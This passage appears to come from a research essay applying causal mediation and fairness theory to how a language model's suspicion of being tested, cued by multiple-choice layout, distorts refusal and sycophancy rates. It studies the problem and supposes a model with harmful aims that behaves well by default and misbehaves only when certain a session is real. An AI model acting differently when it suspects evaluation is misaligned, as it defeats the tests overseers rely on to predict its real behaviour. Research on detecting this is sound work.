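Measuring both shares from the free-form baseline can miss the problem. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example of a drug that activates a protein in the body and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. Suppose a model similarly refuses only when it is asked for a letter *and* suspects a test, and that the multiple-choice layout always makes it suspect one while free text never does.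 Starting from free text, changing only the task or only the belief produces no refusals, yet the model refuses every multiple-choice prompt. The criterion detects this because it applies to every layout f. With f set to multiple-choice, the refusal rate is 1 with the model's own belief and 0 with the free-form belief.

The choice of baseline affects our measure of how badly a model fails, but not whether it passes, since passing requires the belief to have zero effect under both layouts.

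There are more ways to split the effect if we want a separate figure for each path. When one mediator affects the other, Daniel and colleagues count 24 ways to divide a total effect among four paths (one that avoids both mediators, one through each alone and one through both). They suggest grouping paths to reduce this number. The criterion already groups every path through B into a single share, so only the two splits above remain.

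### Why the criterion applies to each question

Suspicion can raise refusals on some questions and lower them on others, so requiring only that the belief has no effect on average across a test's questions could miss effects that cancel out. Suppose the test includes the lock question and "How do I kill a Python process?", which sounds violent but is about stopping a computer program. A model that suspects a test may guess that the tester is looking for needless refusals, and so refuse less. Let the model's refusal probability for this second question be 0.40 + 0.05T − 0.30B, with the same chances of suspicion as before.

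| Multiple-choice refusal rate | Lock question | Python question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the multiple-choice belief | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| With the free-form belief | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The average is 0.30 in both rows, but the extra suspicion raises refusals of the lock question by 18 points and lowers refusals of the Python question by the same amount. This makes the model look more careful about locks and more sensible about Python than it is with ordinary users. A developer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that suspicion was harmless.

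Effects can also cancel within a single question. In some runs the model may think the tester is checking for dangerous answers, and in others for needless refusals. If the two effects cancel in that question's refusal rate, the criterion won't detect them. In fairness research this would be a serious gap, since each person has a claim to fair treatment. It matters less here, because the tester wants to predict refusal rates and doesn't care which runs contain the refusals.

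### Forbidding the belief altogether

A stricter rule would forbid test belief from ever affecting refusals. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination would require this rule, with B as the proxy.

Pearl explains the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Suppose we want to know whether the drug would still work if the manufacturer removed this side effect. We have to disable only the arrow from the drug to the headache. Supposing that nobody has headaches wouldn't tell us, because people also get them for other reasons and will go on taking aspirin.

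The model suspects a test in 20% of free-form runs, which have no lettered options. The criterion removes only the suspicion that the layout adds to this baseline. The model can satisfy the stricter rule by always acting as though B were 0. The four possibilities for the lock question, without the interaction term, are as follows.

| Rule | Multiple-choice refusal rate | Free-form refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
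| None | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Layout may not affect refusals | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Layout may not affect refusals through test belief | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Test belief may not affect refusals | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The two rules about belief differ most clearly when a user asks, "Is this a test?" Let Y now be whether the model says that it thinks so. An honest answer depends on B, but the stricter rule would require the model to give the same answer whatever it believed. An honest model passes the criterion if the wording of the conversation leaves it equally suspicious in both layouts, because exchanging one belief for the other then changes nothing. But if the lettered options make the model more suspicious, an honest answer violates even the criterion, because the model will say yes more often when it sees them. We should therefore apply the criterion to behaviour such as refusing, and exempt what the model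 says about its own beliefs.

The narrower rule also passes more models that refuse partly because they suspect a test. Suppose the model recognises the lock question from a published safety test and is certain, in either layout, that it is being tested. It refuses 45% of the time with the options and 40% without them. Suspicion accounts for 30 points of each rate, but the model passes because the layout doesn't affect the suspicion. This may become the more common case as models grow, since the larger models in Singh and Chaudhary's study relied less on formatting. A tester could apply the criterion to a cue other than layout, but would then have to decide what that cue may legitimately change.

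### Where the analogy is weak

The applicant's sex is a fact about the applicant, while test belief is an inference made by the same model that makes the decision. Fairness research has a near precedent for studying such an inference. As Nilforoshan and colleagues note, researchers sometimes study the decision-maker's *perception* of an applicant's race because nobody can simply change the race itself. Language models present the opposite difficulty, since researchers can easily change a prompt's layout but can't directly set the model's belief about whether it is being tested. If they tell the model that it isn't being tested, the model still has to interpret that statement and may not believe it.

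A model may also refuse without believing that it is being tested. If it saw many multiple-choice safety questions in training, most of them followed by refusals, it might have learned to refuse when it sees lettered options. Nayan and colleagues describe this as a central concern about research on evaluation awareness, since what looks like recognition of a test may be sensitivity to the surface features of benchmarks. In the graph, this habit would be a direct arrow from F to Y. The criterion permits that arrow because it avoids B, and the benevolent observer permits it too, but the sceptic rejects it because it doesn't go through T. I think a tester should side with the sceptic, because the refusal rate is just as misleading when it comes from a habit as when it comes from a suspicion.

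An experiment can at least vary layout and purpose separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) presents both test questions and real users' requests in both a rigid benchmark format and a casual one, using a language model to rewrite the users' requests as benchmark items. This design cuts the arrow from E to F, so a reaction to the layout is no longer mistaken for a reaction to the prompt's purpose. It doesn't set the model's belief, though, and the model may still take a real user's rewritten request for a test.

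The criterion also has a different justification in testing than in fairness. Discrimination is wrong because it wrongs the applicant. In testing, the criterion matters only because tests are supposed to predict how a model behaves in use, since prompts have no claim to equal treatment. A developer could therefore reasonably tolerate a violation too small to affect the decision to release a model, whereas even a small amount of discrimination wrongs somebody.

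Finally, belief comes in degrees, so the example's 80% could mean that in 80% of runs the model is sure it is being tested, or that in every run it is 80% confident. If the chance of refusal rises linearly with confidence, the two readings give the same rates. But if the extra 30 points appear only when confidence exceeds one half, then on the second reading the model would refuse 45% of multiple-choice prompts and 10% of free-form ones, instead of 39% and 16%.

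A yes-or-no variable also doesn't distinguish between not suspecting a test and being confident that there isn't one. *Deployment awareness*, the counterpart of evaluation awareness, is the ability to recognise real use. A model might be unable to tell a well-made test from an ordinary chat, but still be sure that a session is real when it is long and full of details that would be very hard to fake. If it had harmful aims, it could pass every test without recognising any of them, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it was sure the session was real.

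Suppose that 1% of free-form prompts and no multiple-choice prompts make such a model certain that it is in real use, and that it misbehaves exactly when it is certain. The model violates the criterion, because giving it the belief it would have under the multiple-choice layout would lower its free-form rate of misbehaviour from 1% to zero. An auditor who records only whether the model suspects a test would miss this violation. The model misbehaves on 1.25% of the free-form prompts that don't make it suspect a test, which are 80% of all free-form prompts, and on none of the corresponding multiple-choice prompts. Because the recorded belief is the same in both groups, the auditor would attribute the difference to the task and excuse it.

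## Which effects of a layout should count as permitted?

A causal graph shows how variables affect each other, but people have to decide which effects to accept. So far we have accepted effects through the task demands (T) and rejected effects through test belief (B). Real cases are harder to sort, because a model can change its behaviour for several reasons at once. For each reason, it helps to ask whether the effect would remain if the model were certain that the prompt came from real use.

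In the worked example, certainty means setting B to 0 in both layouts. This removes the 18 points that come from suspicion and leaves the 5 that come from the task. The criterion can give a slightly different result because it holds suspicion at the level free text would have raised. When task and belief interact, the task accounts for 7 points at that level but only 5 under certainty.

Tschantz discusses a similar idea from Prince and Schwarcz, who define proxy discrimination as using a feature *because* it tracks the protected attribute. If a model is already certain that nobody is testing it, lettered options give it no further evidence about that, so any effect they still have must have another cause. That cause may also be objectionable, so an effect must persist under certainty to count as permitted, but that alone isn't enough.

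### Answering with a letter

A student who pastes in a quiz question and asks for the letter wants the letter. The letter would still be the right response if the model were certain the use was real, so this effect of the layout is permitted.

It is harder to judge which effects are permitted when the prompt lists options without saying how to answer. Somebody choosing between four padlocks labelled A to D would probably like a sentence of explanation. A model that was certain of real use might add one, while a model that suspected an automatic grader might send only the letter. Both models would pick a padlock, so only leaving out the explanation depends on the suspicion of being tested.

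### Using the options to eliminate wrong answers

Options also give the model information about the answer. If three of four tools have nothing to do with locks, the model can find the fourth without knowing how a pin-tumbler lock works. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from options. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in five forms:

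- the options without the question;
- the question and options together, so that the model could reason about both;
- the question alone, for an answer in free text;
- the question alone at first, with the options only after the model had finished reasoning;
- versions in which "No other option is correct" took the place of one option, and was the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions.

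Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. The gap was larger for *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve because it got 77.34% right without options.

Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. Suppose a model gets 60% right in free text and 90% right with four options. By guessing at random on the 40% it couldn't answer, it would get another 10% right, which makes 70%. Raman and colleagues count only the remaining 20 points as exploitation of the options. With k options, and A for accuracy with options (MC) or in free text (FT), their formula is

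$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right) = (0.90 - 0.25) - 0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.20.$$

Nearly every model still did better with options than without them after a correction for guessing. Working out a slightly wrong answer and then picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. When models had to reason before they saw the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance.

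The study didn't measure whether the models suspected a test. Suspicion might make a model try harder, but it contains no information about which answer is right. Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance from the options alone, so the options do contain such information. The 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about its mistake, so options also affect what a tester can learn from errors.

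Some of the strategies behind these gains would help a real user. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 samples of written reasoning from three of the models, in which the models often recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then picked the right answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong answer. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, though these samples passed three standard checks.

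Other strategies were superficial. One question asked which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

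Elimination would still be mostly justified if the model were certain that a prompt came from real use. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which questions with options made up 7.2% of the tasks in a collection of users' conversations. Somebody who lists four possible causes of a leak wants the model to rule some of them out. But elimination finds the right answer only if the list contains it. An exam writer makes sure that it does, while a householder may leave out the real cause, so a model that was certain it was helping the householder should rely on elimination less. If a student pastes in an exam question, the list still contains the answer even though the prompt comes from real use. We therefore have to separate the model's belief about who wrote the options from its belief about whether anyone is testing it.

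Raman and colleagues found a hint that models think about the question-setter. When reasoning models saw only a list of options that included "No other option is correct", they chose that option 55.82% of the time, compared with 30.05% for other models. It was correct 25% of the time. The reasoning models also more often treated the item as a trick question in their reasoning. They would presumably do this less if they were certain an ordinary user had written the list.

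Some effects of a layout would remain even if the model were certain whether it was being tested, but are still faults. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made 1,000 four-option questions from random words, with a random option marked as correct. They put five worked examples before each question and moved the correct answers in the examples and the question to the same position. Some of the 13 models then scored over 95%, where chance is 25%. Copying the pattern is a sensible way to answer nonsense questions, but letters can also cause errors on real ones. On one science question, Gemma 3 12B reasoned to the right answer and then gave the wrong letter. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the answer in words, the model's answer agreed with its reasoning. A model can make that error without suspecting a test, but a tester still has no reason to excuse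 it.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that says "I don't know" in free text may pick an answer when it sees four options. To see whether this is permitted, let a right answer be worth 1 point, a wrong answer cost c points and abstaining be worth nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

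In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, c is 0 and guessing always raises the expected score. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being right in free text and a 50% chance with options, because it can rule out two of the four. For a user practising for a pub quiz, a wrong answer might lose half a point, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 33%. It should then abstain in free text and answer when it has options, even if it is certain that it is not being tested, so this effect of the layout is permitted.

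For a user trying to identify a loose pill, the penalty for a wrong answer might be 3 points. The threshold for answering is then 75%, and the model should abstain in both layouts. If it guesses anyway because it assumes that exam scoring applies, the layout's effect would disappear under certainty and is forbidden. Whether an effect is permitted therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake, which the layout doesn't show. A tester can avoid this problem by stating the penalty in the prompt, which makes it part of the task.

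Raman and colleagues' results suggest that models often pick one of the listed answers when they could reject them all. When "No other option is correct" was the right choice, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose it 58% of the time. It chose a wrong answer the rest of the time, though some of these may have been honest mistakes rather than guesses.

### Choosing among options on a hazardous question

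If a model refuses a hazardous question less often in multiple-choice form because a letter reveals less than full instructions, the effect is permitted, since that reason also holds in real use. Extra refusals that come from suspecting a safety test are not permitted, and neither is leniency that comes from thinking an answer to a grader can't hurt anybody. Both would disappear if the model were certain it was in real use.

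How much less a one-letter answer reveals than a full one depends on the question. For the lock question, choosing "tension wrench" gives the user nearly everything he asked for. For a procedure with ten steps, one letter reveals very little, but he could ask about each step in turn. A developer might therefore decide that leniency towards multiple-choice questions is unsafe, even though it doesn't depend on whether the model believes it is being tested.

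Certainty wouldn't remove a learned habit of refusing whenever lettered options appear. To rule out that habit, we also need the sceptic's requirement that something in what the prompt asks for justifies the change. The change might be justified because a letter reveals less, but not merely because there are four options.

### When the user announces a practice exam

A trainee locksmith might write, "This is a practice exam. Give me the answer and then explain it." The exam is testing the trainee rather than the model. The model can follow exam conventions even when it is certain that it is in real use, so this effect of the layout is permitted.

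A user who writes "This is a practice exam for you" tells the model that it is being tested. We can't suppose that the model is certain it is in ordinary use without also supposing that it disbelieves the user, so asking what it would do if it were certain gives no clear answer. One workable rule is to count explicit statements in the prompt as part of the task, and only what the model infers beyond them as test belief. A test that includes the announcement would then predict behaviour only in conversations that also include it.

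The rule needs an exception for a user who writes, "This is only a test, so you can tell me." A model that complies does so because it believes nobody will act on the answer. It would not have that reason if it were certain the use was real, so the effect is forbidden even though the user stated the purpose openly.

### Is the layout part of what a test is?

Our graph assumes that we can change one variable and leave the other causal relationships as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption, known as *modularity*, fails for social categories. In their main example, an arrow runs from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. Modularity then implies that all Catholics could attend synagogue on Saturdays instead and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, or in their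 terms partly *constitutes* the category, and is not merely a result of it.

They say the same about sex and choice of department at Berkeley. Part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman is that people associate men with mathematics. If we remove that association to isolate the effect of sex, we are no longer studying the category that made us worry about discrimination.

Lettered options may likewise be part of what a test is, and they are certainly part of what a multiple-choice exam question is. But B is the model's belief that somebody is testing *the model*, which can vary while the layout stays the same. A student's multiple-choice homework question has this layout but isn't a test of the model, many tests use free text, and researchers can rewrite real users' requests as multiple-choice questions.

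Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also distinguish between changing one person and changing the category. A Catholic who stops going to Mass doesn't change what Catholicism is. Similarly, a tester who reformats one prompt doesn't change what lettered options usually mean. If most users started writing in multiple-choice format, the layout would no longer be a sign of testing, and we would have to redraw the graph.

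Their objection does succeed when the user announces an exam for the model, because being tested is then part of the task and we can't vary T and B separately. It also applies to the arrow from layout to task, since a multiple-choice question is by definition a request to choose. This isn't a problem, because the criterion never requires us to separate layout from task.

Another part of their argument doesn't apply to testing. They point out that rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes would be irrational but not discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes have no social significance. In testing, a meaningless quirk can distort a refusal rate as badly as a meaningful one.

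### Is certainty about real use well defined?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what we are changing when we imagine that somebody had a different race. In their example, to evaluate the claim that Nora would have won admission if she hadn't been Latina, we have to imagine a Nora who differs in race but is otherwise almost the same. That may make no sense if race consists of social relations that shape a whole life. Kusner and colleagues suggest changing how others perceive her race instead. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what race is, so we would still have to say what those others are perceiving.

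This objection mostly doesn't apply to layout, because a tester can specify exactly which characters to change, but it does apply to the model's certainty that it is in real use. To change that certainty, we could tell the model that the prompt is real, put the question at the end of a long and realistic conversation, or alter the model's internal state. The first method might make the model more suspicious, and the second gives it new information about the user.

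A model that is certain it is talking to a real person may also form a view of who that person is. Suppose it refuses the lock question 5% of the time for a locked-out tenant and 60% for a likely burglar. Its refusal rate under certainty then depends on who is asking, so we have to specify the asker to get a single value.

Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that designers make such choices explicit by saying, among other things, what the category is, which imagined cases count as similar, and whether the answer changes if they evaluate the counterfactual differently. A tester could similarly fix the imagined user, produce certainty by several methods and compare the results. A request for a letter should get a letter under every method. If the verdict on guessing varies, the tester should report the range.

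### Does the rule make everybody worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of path-specific fairness. They simulate a college that has 100,000 applicants and wants its students to graduate and its class to be diverse. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their test scores, and the college forbids race from influencing admission along this path. The best policy that obeys the rule admits every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score. Without the rule, the college could admit the same number of students and have more graduates and a more diverse class.

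A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if every decision-maker under consideration prefers some other feasible policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that path-specific fair policies are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every possible distribution of applicants, but most of the assumptions in their proof fit refusals poorly.

| Assumption | College admissions | Refusals by a language model |
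|---|---|---|
| A cap limits positive decisions | The college has limited places | Fails: answering one question doesn't use up a place |
| Decision-makers largely agree | They agree on who is worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group, but may value diversity differently | Doubtful: people disagree about whether borderline questions deserve an answer |
| Value adds up case by case | A policy is worth the sum of the applicants it admits | Fails: a test's value depends on comparing behaviour across contexts |
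| Value varies smoothly | No large block of applicants has exactly the same value | Fails for a fixed list of questions, but may roughly hold for all prompts |
| Groups overlap | Each group has worthwhile applicants, and the types of applicant that the rule compares occur in every group | Holds if worthwhile questions appear in both layouts |

Dropping the cap alone wouldn't remove the objection, since almost any restriction can exclude the best policy. How we add up value matters more. If a model refuses the lock question 39% of the time in tests and 16% of the time in use, the tester learns the wrong refusal rate. No sum over separate answers includes that harm, so the model might seem acceptable if we judge each answer separately.

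The lottery also looks less absurd when we apply the same reasoning to a model. The college has to ignore test scores because the forbidden path affects them, and apart from race they are all it knows about its applicants. If it also knew their ages, which race doesn't affect, it could admit people by age alone. (Nilforoshan and colleagues note an exception: if a change of race shifted every score by the same amount, the college could still use scores, with thresholds that differ by that amount.)

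In the model's case, suspicion corresponds to the test score, and the question and the task correspond to age. As long as the layout affects suspicion, the model can satisfy the criterion only if suspicion does not affect how often it refuses. It can still base its decision on the question and the task. The college loses its only evidence about who will graduate, but the model loses little, because it can look for signs of danger in the same prompt that its suspicion is based on.

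The rule could still have a downside if suspicion leads a model to refuse some requests it should refuse. But refusing the same dangerous requests would be just as worthwhile if the user typed them as free text, so the developer should raise the refusal rate in both layouts.

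## Can behaviour alone reveal which route an effect takes?

Suppose two models each refuse the lock question in 39% of multiple-choice runs and 16% of free-form runs. Both suspect a test in 80% of the multiple-choice runs and 20% of the free-form ones. Their refusal probabilities, to three decimal places, are

$$\text{Model T: } P(Y=1) = 0.160 + 0.230\,T$$
$$\text{Model B: } P(Y=1) = 0.083 + 0.383\,B$$

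Model T refuses more often when the prompt asks for a single letter, whether or not it suspects a test. Model B refuses about 8% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 47% of the time when it does, whatever the prompt asks for. In both models, the layout adds 23 points to the refusal rate, all permitted in Model T and all forbidden in Model B. The model in the earlier worked example has the same two refusal rates, but 5 of the 23 points are permitted and 18 are forbidden. A tester who sees only layouts and refusals can't tell the three models apart.

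### Records and randomised layouts

In a related result about fairness, Kilbertus and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that no *observational criterion* can in general determine whether the best possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving. An observational criterion is any standard, such as demographic parity, that an auditor can check from the joint distribution of the attribute, the features, the outcome and the prediction.

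The proof uses two imaginary populations. In both, the attribute A is +1 or −1, the outcome is positive or negative, and the auditor sees two features, X₁ and X₂, of which X₁ is resolving.

- In the "resolved" population, A affects X₁, and X₁ affects the outcome. The log odds of a positive outcome are 2X₁, so the best predictor uses X₁ alone. (X₂ is just X₁ − A and adds nothing.)
- In the "unresolved" population, A affects the outcome directly, the outcome affects X₂, and X₁ is just the sum A + X₂. The best predictor uses A and X₂, which contribute 2A and 2X₂ to the log odds.

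But 2A + 2X₂ equals 2X₁, so the two predictors give everyone the same score. Kilbertus and colleagues choose the remaining details so that the joint distribution is also the same in both populations. Any statistic computed from the records is therefore identical in the two, even though the attribute reaches the prediction only through a resolving variable in one population and bypasses that variable in the other.

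The match depends on an exact numerical balance. Statisticians often assume that such coincidences don't occur, which is called *faithfulness*. Under this assumption, an auditor can sometimes recover the path from records. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations arise naturally when people design predictors, and their own remedy for proxy discrimination makes two paths cancel exactly.

A tester of language models can choose each prompt's layout at random as well as read records, but 0.39 and 0.16 are already the rates that this experiment would give for Model T and Model B. Randomising the layout yields only the total effect of 0.23, and a million more runs would make that figure more precise without dividing it between the routes.

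### A 24-point gap with an unknown route

The sycophancy gap of 24 percentage points between questions and other prompts, mentioned at the start, is a real total effect of this kind. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured it in *Ask Don't Tell*. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements affirming or denying the claim, ranging from a plain assertion to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 prompts ten times each, and two grader models scored every response for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

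Responses to questions scored near zero, and the statistical analysis put the gap at 24 percentage points on the 15-point scale. This is a difference in scores, not in the share of responses that were sycophantic. Its size is hard to interpret because 24% of the scale is 3.6 points, while the median score across all conditions was 1.

Every claim appeared in every form, so the topic can't explain the gap, but several routes could. A question, unlike a statement, is a request for an assessment, so the models may have been responding to a different task. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, suggests instead that models infer how committed the user is to a position and agree more with committed users, which would be a third mediator beside task demands and the belief that they are being tested. Some prompts may also have looked more like test items than others, since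 few people type "The user believes that..." about themselves, but Dubois and colleagues didn't measure whether the models suspected a test.

Some evidence supports the commitment route. Sycophancy rose with the certainty of the statement, and was higher with "I believe" than with "the user believes". But on the statistical model's scale, it rose by 2.79 from a question to a plain statement and by only 0.96 from a plain statement to a conviction. Either a plain statement already sounds far more committed than a question, or most of the first increase comes from something else, such as the task.

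A second experiment gives the task route some support. When Dubois and colleagues told the models to restate the user's claim as a question and respond to that, sycophancy fell by 0.97, even though the user's words were still in the prompt. When a separate model did the rewriting and the responding model never saw the original, it fell by 1.68. So more than half of the larger reduction was possible without hiding the user's commitment, though restating a claim might also make a model give that commitment less weight.

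### The mediation formula

The tester can get further if she also records whether the model suspected a test in each run. Pearl's *mediation formula* then gives the refusal rate for the multiple-choice layout with the free-form belief. For a single question it is

$$P(Y(1,B(0))=1) = \sum_b P(Y=1 \mid F=1, B=b)\,P(B=b \mid F=0).$$

We take the refusal rate at each level of belief from the multiple-choice runs, and weight it by how often that belief occurs in the free-form runs. The model in the worked example refuses 45% of multiple-choice runs when it suspects a test and 15% when it doesn't, so

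$$0.45 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.21.$$

We previously got this figure from the model's equations, which nobody knows for a real model. Here we calculate it from four frequencies that a tester could count. The same calculation gives 0.39 for Model T and 0.16 for Model B, so it distinguishes all three models.

The formula requires measuring B, and errors in that measurement carry over into the result. It also requires that B and Y have no hidden common cause. The content of the question is an obvious common cause. Suppose half the prompts in each layout are about locks and half are about soup, and suspicion has no effect on this model's refusals.

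| Question | Refusal rate in either layout | Suspects a test, multiple-choice | Suspects a test, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Soup | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Among multiple-choice runs with suspicion, three quarters are about locks, so the refusal rate is 0.30. Among those without suspicion, only an eighth are about locks, so the rate is 0.05. If the tester pools the questions, the formula gives 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.10. The actual multiple-choice rate is 0.20, so she would attribute 10 percentage points to suspicion when it contributes none.

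The tester can avoid this by applying the formula to each question separately, as the criterion requires anyway. But even with a fixed question, chance differences between runs can act as common causes. In one run the model might write in its reasoning that the user sounds like a burglar, which could make it both more suspicious of a test and more likely to refuse. If the layout doesn't affect how often such remarks appear, she can record them and compare runs with the same remarks.

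The formula also requires *overlap*, which means that the multiple-choice runs must include some in which the model doesn't suspect a test. If the model suspects one in 99% of 1,000 multiple-choice runs, only ten runs show how it behaves without suspicion, and the formula gives those ten a weight of 0.8. With a true refusal rate of 15%, the standard error of the final figure would be about 9 points, so the usual margin of two standard errors would be about 18 points, as large as the effect she is trying to measure. If the model always suspects a test when it sees four options, she has no multiple-choice runs without suspicion to use.

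The formula pairs a belief from one layout with behaviour under the other, so it further assumes that the belief the model would form in free text is statistically independent of how it would respond to the multiple-choice version at each fixed belief. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) explains that independence across counterfactual worlds is what makes nested counterfactuals identifiable, meaning computable from the data and the causal assumptions. This assumption is harder to check because no run has both layouts, so no ordinary experiment tests it directly.

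### Recanting witnesses

Measuring everything may still not be enough if there is a recanting witness, a variable that the source affects directly and that lies on both a permitted and a forbidden path. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, identified this obstacle when they worked out which path-specific effects controlled experiments can determine. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the result precisely. In a graph without hidden variables and with independent noise, the effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. (With hidden common causes, as *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) recounts, Shpitser extended the condition from single variables to groups, or *districts*.)

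According to *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012), the variable is called a "recanting witness" because it "changes the story". On one path it takes the value it would have with the cause present, and on the other the value it would have with the cause absent.

If the source is the actual setting E, the format F is the recanting witness. Isolating the part of the effect that passes through suspicion would then require the same prompt to be multiple-choice for one path and free-form for the other. Taking F as the source avoids this problem because the arrows F→T and F→B are separate.

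But a recanting witness can reappear inside the model. Suppose the model sometimes writes in its reasoning, "This looks like an exam question," and that this sentence might lead it both to read the prompt as a request for a bare letter and to suspect a test. The sentence is then a recanting witness, because the paths from F divide only after it. The task demands, T, also become one if being asked for a single letter raises suspicion, because T then lies on both the permitted path F→T→Y and the forbidden path F→T→B→Y.

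To see what goes wrong, imagine a model that writes the exam sentence in half of its runs, under either layout. When it writes the sentence, it takes the prompt to want a bare letter and suspects a test. When it doesn't, it does neither. It refuses only if both conditions hold, so it refuses half the time under either layout. Two different mechanisms could produce this behaviour:

- The layout never matters. Any run that contains the sentence would also have contained it under the other layout.
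- The layout always matters. Any run that contains the sentence would have lacked it under the other layout.

Suppose the model gets its reading of the task from the multiple-choice layout and its belief from the free-form one. Under the mechanism where layout never matters, the reading and the belief agree in every run, so the model still refuses half the time and meets the criterion. Under the other mechanism they always conflict, so the model never refuses, which violates the criterion. No experiment that sets the layout, the sentence, the task or the belief to chosen values can tell these mechanisms apart, because they differ only in how a run under one layout pairs with the same run under the other.

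A tester could try to observe the pairing in software by reusing the same random numbers for both layouts. But the answer would depend on how the program turns random numbers into words, because two programs can give every word the same probability and still pair the runs differently. An answer that changes with the sampling program is of little use to a tester who wants to predict refusal rates.

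A deterministic link removes the difficulty. If every multiple-choice prompt produced the exam sentence and no free-form prompt did, we would know the sentence's value under both layouts in every run, so there would be no pairing left to discover. For the same reason, an arrow from T to B would cause no problem in the worked example, where the layout fixes the task exactly. Making the whole model deterministic, by always choosing its most likely next word, could cause a different problem, because each prompt would then produce one fixed belief. If the two layouts produced different beliefs, the tester would never see the multiple-choice layout together with the free-form belief, and overlap would fail.

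A witness is also harmless if the effects of T and B on refusals add and the tester measures both, since the average then depends only on how often each occurs. Alternatively, she can estimate a narrower effect, the one along F→B→Y alone, with the sentence held at its free-form value on every path. This effect has no witness, and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* gives assumptions under which observing the sentence makes an effect of this form identifiable. The estimate would leave out any suspicion that arises through the sentence, which could be most of it.

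### Bounding the effect

Data that can't determine an effect may still limit it to a range. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *PC-Fairness* how to find that range for path-specific counterfactual fairness. They replace the unknown noise with a finite list of the ways each variable could respond to its causes. The exam sentence has four: it could appear under both layouts, under neither, only in multiple-choice or only in free text. The observed frequencies limit how common each response can be, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest effects within those limits. No tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions.

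Suppose the exam sentence now appears in 80% of multiple-choice runs and 20% of free-form runs, and the tester has established that the model refuses only when it both reads the task as a request for a letter and suspects a test. It refuses in 80% of multiple-choice runs and 20% of free-form runs. If it saw the multiple-choice layout but held the belief about being tested that it would have formed under the free-form layout, it would refuse only in runs where the sentence would appear under both layouts. Those make up at most 20% of runs and perhaps none. Suspicion therefore accounts for between 60 and 80 points of the 80% refusal rate, so the tester knows that the model violates the criterion. In the earlier case, where the sentence appeared half the time under each layout, the range is 0 to 50 points, and she can't tell whether the model violates it.

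Wu and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with known answers. Where a hidden common cause linked the variables, the bounds for one group of individuals ran from −45 to 55 points. The true effect was 15, but the bounds left it unclear whether the effect was positive or negative. Where the noise terms were independent, the bounds for the whole population ran from 17.7 to 18.4 points, with a true effect of 17.9, while an earlier method gave −26 to 27. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because effects for particular groups are harder to bound than population averages. Still, a tester who needs only average refusal rates and can rule out hidden common causes has a much better chance of getting a useful answer. She also has to know the causal graph, which the method takes as given.

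### Splitting the layout

The statisticians James Robins and Thomas Richardson suggested splitting a cause into parts that act along different routes, which avoids having to imagine one cause taking two values at once. The effects of the parts are known as *separable effects*. For example, a tester might split a multiple-choice layout into a list of options, written as an ordinary sentence, and exam-like features, such as a question number and the heading "Section B". The tester then randomises the two parts independently.

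If the option list affects only the task and the trimmings affect only suspicion, the refusal rates in the worked example are as follows.

| | No trimmings | Exam trimmings |
|---|---|---|
| **No option list** | 0.16 | 0.34 |
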